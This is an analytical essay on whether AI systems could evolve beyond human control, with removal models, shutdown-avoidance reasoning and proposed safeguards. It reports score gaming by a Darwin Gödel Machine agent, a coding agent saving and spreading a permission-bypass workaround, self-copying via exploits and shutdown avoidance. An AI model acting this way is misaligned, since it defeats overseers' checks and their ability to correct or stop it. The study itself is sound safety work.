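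In their reply, Müller and colleagues say that breeding can fail even when people keep control, because people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails once in a million uses, a developer who tests it 100,000 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure. But if people then use it 100 million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that this is a risk, but notes that dog breeders also selected by appearance and behaviour for millennia without knowing any genetics. Dog breeding shows that selection can work without such knowledge, but it is less reassuring about rare failures, because a dog that bites harms only those near it, while a fault in a widely used model is present in every copy.

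Boudry argues that language models produce deceptive text because they learned from human writing and continue the story they are given. Companies train against deception when they notice it, so deceptive behaviour makes a model less likely to be continued. Müller and colleagues respond that the origin of deception matters less than its effects. They argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolves or comes from training, and that this leverage could help the systems gain the ability to replicate with inherited variation.

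In his later essay, Boudry says that real deception must serve the deceiver's interests, and that a language model has none. A moth with misleading wing patterns doesn't intend to deceive either, but successful deception benefits its genes by leading to more copies of them. A deployed model's future doesn't depend in this way on whether it fools a user. This is a good reason not to explain today's deceptive outputs as evolved survival strategies. But it doesn't answer the point about leverage, since a false statement can give a system access to a server whether or not the system benefits.

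Müller and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that the threat is near. In one, AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and in the other they did so by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this self-copying did not result from evolution, but say it allows a transition to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry's later essay does not discuss these studies. The studies make the self-copying required for an ecosystem scenario more plausible, but such a scenario also needs inherited differences between copies.

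The two sides also disagree about a comparison with COVID-19. In the April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". In a press release, KVAB (2026), the Belgian academy to which Steels belongs, describes this as a moment when AI agents unintentionally endanger the world and nobody can stop them quickly. Boudry objects that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had undergone selection in wild animals for a very long time, while AI systems have always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues say they meant instead that the routes by which animal diseases reach people were known before 2020, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and thinks regulation would have made a pandemic less likely but not impossible.

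Boudry's point about history is relevant to how well an escaped AI would cope. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, says that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in nature, but that many return to the wild successfully anyway.

The most general dispute is about precaution. Müller and colleagues cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that this approach leaves out the benefits people lose when they reject a technology. His examples include nuclear energy, whose rejection led to more deaths from air pollution, and the AstraZeneca vaccine, which several countries suspended over blood clots although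 COVID-19 caused far more of them.

Müller and colleagues draw a stronger rule from the Rio wording than it supports, because deciding whether a measure is cost-effective requires weighing its costs. But Boudry's examples don't count against every precaution. He accepts that a truly catastrophic and irreversible risk may justify special caution, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

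### When removal is imperfect

Boudry also agrees that feral AI would be hard to eradicate. The April paper likens attempts to control it to using antibiotics, because imperfect control favours whatever can evade it. A small model shows how this could happen.

Suppose a self-copying program has spread to a million computers, and there are also 100 copies of a variant that is better at hiding. In each cycle, every copy makes one more copy, and defenders then remove 99% of the ordinary copies and 40% of the variants. Each cycle therefore multiplies the number of ordinary copies by 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 and the number of variants by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

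| Cycle | Ordinary copies | Variants | Variants' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 20,000 | 120 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 400 | 144 | 26% |
| 3 | 8 | 173 | 96% |

The variants keep growing in number by 20% per cycle and pass a million in cycle 51, even though the 99.98% fall in the total over the first three cycles would look like a success.

To find out how much removal is enough, let r be the factor by which a type grows in each cycle before removal, and q the share that defenders remove. The type declines if

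r(1 − q) < 1, which means q > 1 − 1/r.

If the copies double every cycle, defenders must remove more than 50% of them in each search. If defenders search only every second cycle, the copies double twice between searches, so r is 4 and defenders must remove more than 75%. At r = 10, the threshold is 90%.

The condition must hold for every variant, not just on average. In the first cycle, defenders remove about 99% of all copies, far above the 50% threshold, but less than half of the variants. If they keep using the same methods, the average share they remove falls to about 43% by the fourth cycle because most remaining copies are variants.

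In this model, removing ordinary copies raises the variant's share of the population, but doesn't create the variant or make it grow faster. Without removal, both types would double and the variant would remain one copy in 10,000. If copies competed for a limited number of computers, removing ordinary copies would also increase the number of variants by freeing space for them.

A population that starts with no variants could still produce one. Suppose each new copy of the ordinary program has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming the variant. The ordinary program makes about 1.02 million copies before it dies out, so it produces about one variant on average. If defenders catch each variant independently with probability 0.4, a new variant has a one-in-three chance of founding a lasting lineage. The chance that at least one does is then about 29%. If defenders had started when there were only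 1,000 copies, that chance would have been about 0.03%.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- Copies reproduce without human help, and variants pass on their ability to hide.
- Hiding has no cost. If it slowed growth from a factor of 2 to 1.5, the threshold would be 33%, and removing 40% of variants would be enough.
- The program never runs out of computers to spread to.
- Defenders never improve. If they learned to catch 60% of variants, the number of variants would shrink by 20% per cycle.

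Boudry is optimistic mainly because defenders improve. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. However, he and Friederich describe most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution because they have no source of variation, so their history is only limited evidence about programs that do evolve. Parasites depend on living hosts. A self-replicating AI might likewise depend on people to maintain its hardware, but the cyanobacteria did not depend on the organisms they displaced.

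The model describes an ecosystem scenario. In a breeder scenario, people choose r. If they stop making copies, r is 1 and the threshold is zero, so even slow removal eventually eliminates every variant, as long as it catches some of each. The model therefore shows why escape would make control so much harder, but not how likely an escape is.

### Self-preservation as a means to other goals

AI systems might also preserve themselves without evolution. According to the instrumental convergence argument, most goals give an agent a reason to stay operational, because it can't pursue them after it has been shut down. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead" (quoted by Boudry in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*). Boudry and Friederich trace the argument to Omohundro and Bostrom and set it aside in their paper because it doesn't involve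 natural selection.

Suppose an AI agent's only goal is to get a report finished. The probability that the report gets finished is 0.9 if the agent keeps running, and 0.2 if someone shuts it down and a person takes over. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown, unless doing so would lower the chance of success by 0.7 or more. If its operators instead want to replace it with a newer model that would succeed with probability 0.95, the same agent has a reason to accept shutdown.

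An evolved tendency to survive could instead make an AI's continued existence an unconditional goal, in which case Boudry and Friederich would call the AI selfish in the full sense. Such an AI would resist replacement in both cases, so comparing them could help researchers distinguish the explanations. However, an agent might also avoid shutdown because it learned the behaviour from human writing.

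Instrumental convergence can apply to a single AI system, but only if it has goals, foresees its shutdown and plans around it. Selection does not require any system to plan, though it does need a population with inherited differences. A commenter on *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable* draws a similar line between explicit planning and effects that the outside world selects for, which an AI system need not track internally.

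Selection and instrumental convergence can also work together. In Hendrycks's story, many agents come to preserve themselves because they can achieve their goals only while they keep functioning. Selection could then spread the agents that do this well. If so, self-preservation would evolve in far fewer generations than if it had to start from nothing.

Boudry also rejects instrumental convergence. He distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which persist in every situation, from the narrow targets of computer programs. A language model that receives no request does nothing. He concludes that a desire for self-preservation must either be programmed directly or come from thousands of generations of blind selection. This is a fair objection to assuming that intelligence brings drives with it. But an agent with no permanent drive to survive can still avoid shutdown during a long task if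 it pursues the task competently and recognises shutdown as an obstacle.

### Mechanism, timing and precaution

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does market competition favour self-preserving AI? | Mechanism | Data on whether systems that are harder to shut down have more successors |
| Does selecting for cognitive ability weaken control? | Mechanism | Shutdown tests on more and less capable models with similar training |
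| How close is AI to evolving without human control? | Timing | Tests of whether self-made copies inherit differences that affect their survival |
| How much should people give up to reduce the risk? | Precaution | Estimates of the costs and benefits of particular measures |

Hendrycks disagrees with Boudry and Friederich mainly about which traits selection would favour while people choose which AI systems to use. He expects competition between companies to favour selfish traits, whereas they expect people's choices to select against such traits. Neither side has measured whether self-preserving systems leave more successors.

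Müller and colleagues agree with Boudry about mechanism more than their exchange suggests. Both sides accept that breeding differs from blind selection and that imperfect removal would favour variants that escape it. They disagree about whether greater cognitive ability weakens control, but their main dispute is over timing. Rana and Singh note that no measurable thresholds separate breeder settings from ecosystem settings, so the two sides have no agreed way to tell how close a system is to the boundary between them.

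Evidence can narrow the disagreement about precaution but can't remove it. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 1% may still differ over how much of AI's benefits they would give up to avoid it.

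## Keeping reproduction and selection under human control

Boudry disagrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry about how soon AI could evolve without human control, but both sides want people to keep control over its reproduction. Evolution needs copying, inheritance, variation and selection, and agents also need computers to run on. A safeguard can limit any of these. Researchers have used some limits in experiments, while others exist only as proposals:

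| Part limited | Used in experiments | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A fixed search program creates all lasting copies | Central human control of all AI reproduction |
| Inheritance | An archive of every agent and its code changes | Variants that developers can revoke after release |
| Variation | Agents can change only their own code | Caps on the novelty or complexity of new candidates |
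| Selection | Tests that agents can't see | A separate authority that approves every lasting change |
| Access to resources | Sandboxes, time limits, simulated machines | A ban on agents acquiring cloud computing by themselves |

Most of the middle column comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues ran its agents in sandboxes (isolated environments) with time limits and little network access, and found no harmful or malicious behaviour. This is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because every run used them and the agents may never have tried to escape.

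### Copying

An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine writes the changes to its successor, but a search program that it can't alter chooses the parents and stores the offspring. If people stop that program, reproduction stops. This design also prevents the search from improving its own way of choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues accepted this limit to save computing time, and say it may slow the system's progress. The safeguard would fail if an agent found another way to copy itself, for example by starting a second instance on a rented server.

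Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend much broader control in a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They say the reproduction of AI systems should stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", because anything less favours systems that can escape it. The removal model in the previous section suggests a weaker requirement, which is that people must remove every variant, including those nobody has noticed, faster than it spreads.

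Central control is hard to reconcile with models whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't recall a downloaded file, and anyone who has the file can copy it, alter it or merge it with other models. Taken literally, the recommendation would mean either ending open releases or requiring official permission for every copy, and it still wouldn't cover models already in circulation. Either measure would also end much of the independent research and cheap customisation that open models allow.

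A narrower rule could restrict only copying that no person decides on, leaving people free to copy models themselves. Boudry supports a similar ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But the owner of an open model could still build such an agent from it. Companies that rent out computers could refuse to host the agent, but it would be much harder to police computers that people own. The statement does not specify which kind of rule it calls for.

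### Inheritance

A lineage record lists each variant's parents, changes, test results and approvals. Müller and colleagues propose treating variants of AI models as genetic material, which would make such records a basic requirement.

For agents that keep notes and tools, the record has to cover more than copies of the whole agent. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe a coding agent that gets past a permission check and saves the workaround as a reusable skill. The skill earns a high score and is reused in later tasks, and a model trained on those tasks may learn the same shortcut. Deleting the original skill at that point would not change the later skills or the model.

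Suppose skill A contains the workaround, skill B is a rewrite of A, and skill D combines B with a harmless skill C. A company then trains a model on logs of agents using D. If A turns out to be unsafe, the company can see from the record that it should check B, D and the model. If nobody recorded that D came partly from B, the company will miss both D and the model.

Keeping such records takes storage and work, and deleting everything descended from A may also remove useful abilities. Records can also fail when agents summarise their experience in new words and lose track of where it came from. Even a complete record shows only which systems could have inherited a behaviour. To confirm that they did, Gong and colleagues say, people have to test those systems or intervene at the source. They propose a separate experiment to find out whether an unsafe behaviour persists in an agent after its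 source is gone, and whether a repair lasts:

1. Save a copy of the agent, then give it a faulty experience or misleading feedback.
2. Let it keep updating itself.
3. Remove the source of the fault, but keep everything the agent has built since.
4. Test whether the unsafe behaviour remains.
5. Repair the agent, let it resume updating, and test whether the behaviour returns.

The experimenters also have to prevent the agent from meeting the same fault again, or they can't tell a lasting effect from repeated exposure.

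### Variation

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could change only their own code. Gong and colleagues suggest a similar rule for coding agents, which could propose new skills but could not modify security tests or expand their own permissions. These restrictions rule out any improvement that depends on changing the protected parts. They also have to cover everything a test relies on, because one Darwin Gödel Machine agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code looked for, without changing the scoring code itself.

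*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting how far a new candidate may depart from known behaviour. Suppose a robot is known to be safe at 1 metre per second, and each new controller may change the speed by at most 0.1 metres per second. If the limit is always measured from the original speed, no descendant will exceed 1.1 metres per second, and the search soon runs out of new speeds to try. If it is measured from the parent's speed, the search can continue, but it needs a new safety test along the way because ten steps are enough to reach 2 metres per second.

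Sheth and colleagues also propose a complexity budget, which would keep new candidates simple enough for people to evaluate. This would rule out some good solutions, and it wouldn't exclude harmful candidates that are simple, such as Tierra's first parasite, which was shorter than its ancestor.

### Selection

Selection can make a system more dangerous even if most of the proposed changes are safe. Gong and colleagues measure this effect as

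Δ = Σ pₖrₖ − Σ qₖrₖ

where rₖ is the measured risk of candidate k, qₖ its share of the proposals and pₖ its share of what the system accepts. In their example, two equally common proposals lead to harmful actions at rates of 10% and 30%, so the average is 20%. If the system always accepts the second, perhaps because it completes more tasks, the average risk of what it accepts is 30% and Δ is 10 percentage points. Calculating Δ requires keeping and testing the rejected candidates too, which most searches have no other reason to do.

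One remedy is to reject candidates that fail a safety check, however well they perform. Gong and colleagues also want to separate the power to approve lasting changes from the power to propose them. A second evaluator helps less than it seems to if it misses the same problems as the first, for instance because both learned from the same data. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, hiding the scoring code made agents game their scores less often but didn't prevent it. Ofria's last fix in Avida worked because it left organisms no separate test to recognise.

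People could also judge candidates themselves, but this quickly takes too much time. Digital Red Queen's search for specialists ran 1,000 iterations against each of 294 opponents, so a person who spent one minute on each new warrior would need 4,900 hours. Sheth and colleagues suggest checking every candidate with an automatic monitor that uses few resources and passing suspicious ones to a more resource-intensive judge. An unsafe candidate that the monitor misses never reaches that judge, and if it performs well, the algorithm will keep and copy it.

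### Access to resources

A Core War program has almost no way to affect anything outside its game. The simulator reads it as data and changes the simulated memory accordingly. No instruction in the language opens a file or connects to a network, so getting better at fighting does not help a program escape the simulator. On an ordinary computer, the program would just be text. Kumar and colleagues say the generated code cannot run outside this artificial machine.

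The simulator could still have faults. Feldt's aircraft software exploited a fault in its simulator to get perfect scores, but escaping a simulator would take a much more serious fault, one that let a simulated program run commands on the host computer. A person could also copy a warrior's strategy into real software.

An agent with tools writes commands that real computers carry out. The skills that make it useful, such as writing software and getting past errors, would also help it copy itself or obtain more computing power. A sandbox can block these actions, but the agent usually needs files, websites or online services for its work, and each is a possible way out of the sandbox. Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, describe a trade-off between how useful an agent is and how controllable it is. Isolation barely limits the search in Core War because the opponents are inside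 the simulator too, but an agent that books travel or repairs a company's software could not do its job in complete isolation.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend in their April paper that evolving systems be kept in a truly isolated sandbox until people have tested and understood them, according to the blog post *Evolving AI* (2026). *Evolving AI* questions whether this is enough, because a deceptive system might trick people into releasing it. Avida's organisms could not plan, yet they passed Ofria's test and replicated faster outside it, so this problem could arise even in systems much simpler than those the post describes.

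### The tension between control and creativity

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain why open-ended searches are especially hard to control. An engineer who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy, but someone who hopes that intelligence will evolve in a simulated world may reward only survival and reproduction, guessing that this will eventually produce intelligence. If the agents can learn, they may also develop incentives of their own. Human hunger, for example, evolved because it kept people alive, but it can lead to obesity where food is plentiful.

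A designer can influence the results of an open-ended search only indirectly, much as a regulator influences an economy. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two ways of organising science. A central agency that assigns every topic and restricts what researchers share will probably miss many discoveries, while a completely open community will make more of them, but these may include better biological weapons. They don't claim to know the right balance between control and openness.

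They also argue that the gap between what a search rewards and what its agents pursue can be valuable. In their view, nearly everything of moral worth in human life, including justice and love, comes from people's ability to pursue ends other than reproduction. This is a reason not to assume that every such gap is harmful, but it rests on the single case of human evolution, as judged by humans themselves.

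The evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Breeders controlled which foxes reproduced, while the toads reproduced on their own, so these examples support keeping AI in a breeder scenario. They provide less evidence about whether anyone could steer an ecosystem of AI agents.

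Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations and mostly propose experiments. In one, researchers would run an open-ended search for a while, split it into several copies with different random numbers, and see how far the copies diverge. In another, a MAP-Elites search would have to fill certain cells of its grid with good solutions without ever finding good solutions for a list of forbidden cells. In a simpler version, novelty search would have to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing a robot that crashes into a wall. These experiments would measure how much a given restriction reduces creativity.

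Sheth and colleagues argue that unpredictability is built into open-ended AI. They adopt a definition of novelty under which, for any times t < t′, there is a later time t* such that

E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ′)] < E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ*)]

Here Aₜ is what the system produces at time t, Mₜ is an observer's model based on everything up to time t, and L is the model's prediction error. Whenever an observer stops learning, the system will therefore later produce something harder for them to predict. Sheth and colleagues conclude that people can't foresee whether future products will be safe, and that passing a safety test today may be weak evidence of safety after further evolution.

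The conclusion is too broad. Nobody can predict the next Core War champion, but the game's rules prevent it from opening a network connection. The argument applies much more strongly to safeguards that rely on predicting behaviour, such as a list of forbidden actions, than to limits on what a system can reach.

Sheth and colleagues also describe an "impossible triangle" in which a system can't have safety, speed and novelty all at once. For example, drug discovery should give up speed or novelty, while games and art can accept less safety. They present no measurements of this trade-off. Core War suggests that a system can sometimes have all three if its products don't have to be useful outside the simulation.

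Their other proposals include safety training that continues as the system changes, mandatory audits of sufficiently capable systems, and a second open-ended AI that searches for harmful products before the main system reaches them. They also acknowledge objections that too many restrictions could stop progress, that present systems are too weak to need them, and that control is futile because such systems are inherently uncontrollable.

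### Testing for a complete evolutionary loop

In July 2026 Rana and Singh proposed an "evolvability risk assessment" that asks whether an AI system, including the software around it, could become a lineage. It covers five properties:

- Replication: the system can copy itself or create new instances.
- Heredity: prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist and pass on.
- Variation: something rewrites, fine-tunes or merges what the system inherits.
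- Selection: rewards, user engagement, sales or success at evading removal favour some variants.
- Access: the system can reach browsers, cloud computers, robots or an institution's internal processes.

Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models, reward models and deployment settings. They could release an agent only if it ran in a sandbox, could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, had its high-risk actions recorded in independent logs, and passed shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions. Each variant would also carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke.

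Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of these conditions are yes-or-no rules. The letter doesn't specify how much heredity or selection a system needs before the rules apply, and reports no trial of the assessment.

They also say that many current governance frameworks would not detect a complete evolutionary loop, citing the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and a 2023 risk-management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In their account, such frameworks focus on matters like intended use, model capability, human oversight, cybersecurity and monitoring after release, which do not by themselves show when a system has become a population of agents that persist, change and undergo selection. The letter does not examine either document's provisions or discuss AI companies' own safety frameworks, so it doesn't settle whether any law or company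 policy in force in late 2026 includes a test for such a population.

A test of replication alone, such as Zhou and Freeman's at Anthropic, would not be enough, because exact copies don't evolve. It would also miss an agent that can't copy itself but adds evolving skills to a shared library.

### Two cases

The five properties give very different results for Digital Red Queen's search in Core War and for a company's coding agent with tools and a lasting memory:

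| Property | Core War search | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | The search program makes all lasting copies. Copies that a warrior makes of itself disappear after the battle | Depends on whether the agent can start new instances |
| Heredity | Source code | Memories, skills and tools |
| Variation | A language model rewrites the code | The agent rewrites its skills and notes |
| Selection | A score for surviving battles | Reuse of whatever completes tasks |
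| Access | Only the simulated memory | Command line, websites and online services |

The Core War search has heredity, variation and strong selection for survival, and its software does the copying. But it lacks access, which matters more than how many of the other properties it has, so an assessment should give access extra weight. Simply counting properties would make the search look nearly as risky as the coding agent, even though it needs little beyond a sound simulator.

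Kumar and colleagues suggest using similar methods to discover real cybersecurity attacks and defences. The algorithm could stay the same, but the candidates would be programs that work on ordinary computers, so the search would need much stricter containment.

The coding agent may have an evolutionary loop even if it can't start new instances, because its skills can spread. Suppose many agents share a library in which a workaround that bypasses permissions completes 90% of tasks and a safe method completes 75%. If agents reuse each method in proportion to its number of successes, the ratio of workaround uses to safe uses grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, and the workaround goes from 1% of uses to half in about 25 rounds.

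If a monitor detects 30% of the violations and those tasks are counted as failures, the workaround's success rate falls to 63% and selection favors the safe method. In this example, detecting about 17% of violations would be enough to remove the workaround's advantage. But a version of the workaround that the monitor never detects would spread as fast as it would with no monitor.

Rana and Singh's conditions would block the most direct ways for this agent to copy itself, by forbidding it to acquire cloud computing or deploy itself. Revocable signatures are harder to apply, because the agent changes whenever it writes to its memory. Someone has to approve every note if the signature covers the memory, but if it covers only the prompt and the tools, the agent can store an unsafe workaround in its memory while its signature stays valid. The developer could instead let agents keep private notes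 but require approval before a skill enters the shared library. That would slow the spread of good skills as well as bad ones, and each agent could still act on its own unsafe notes.
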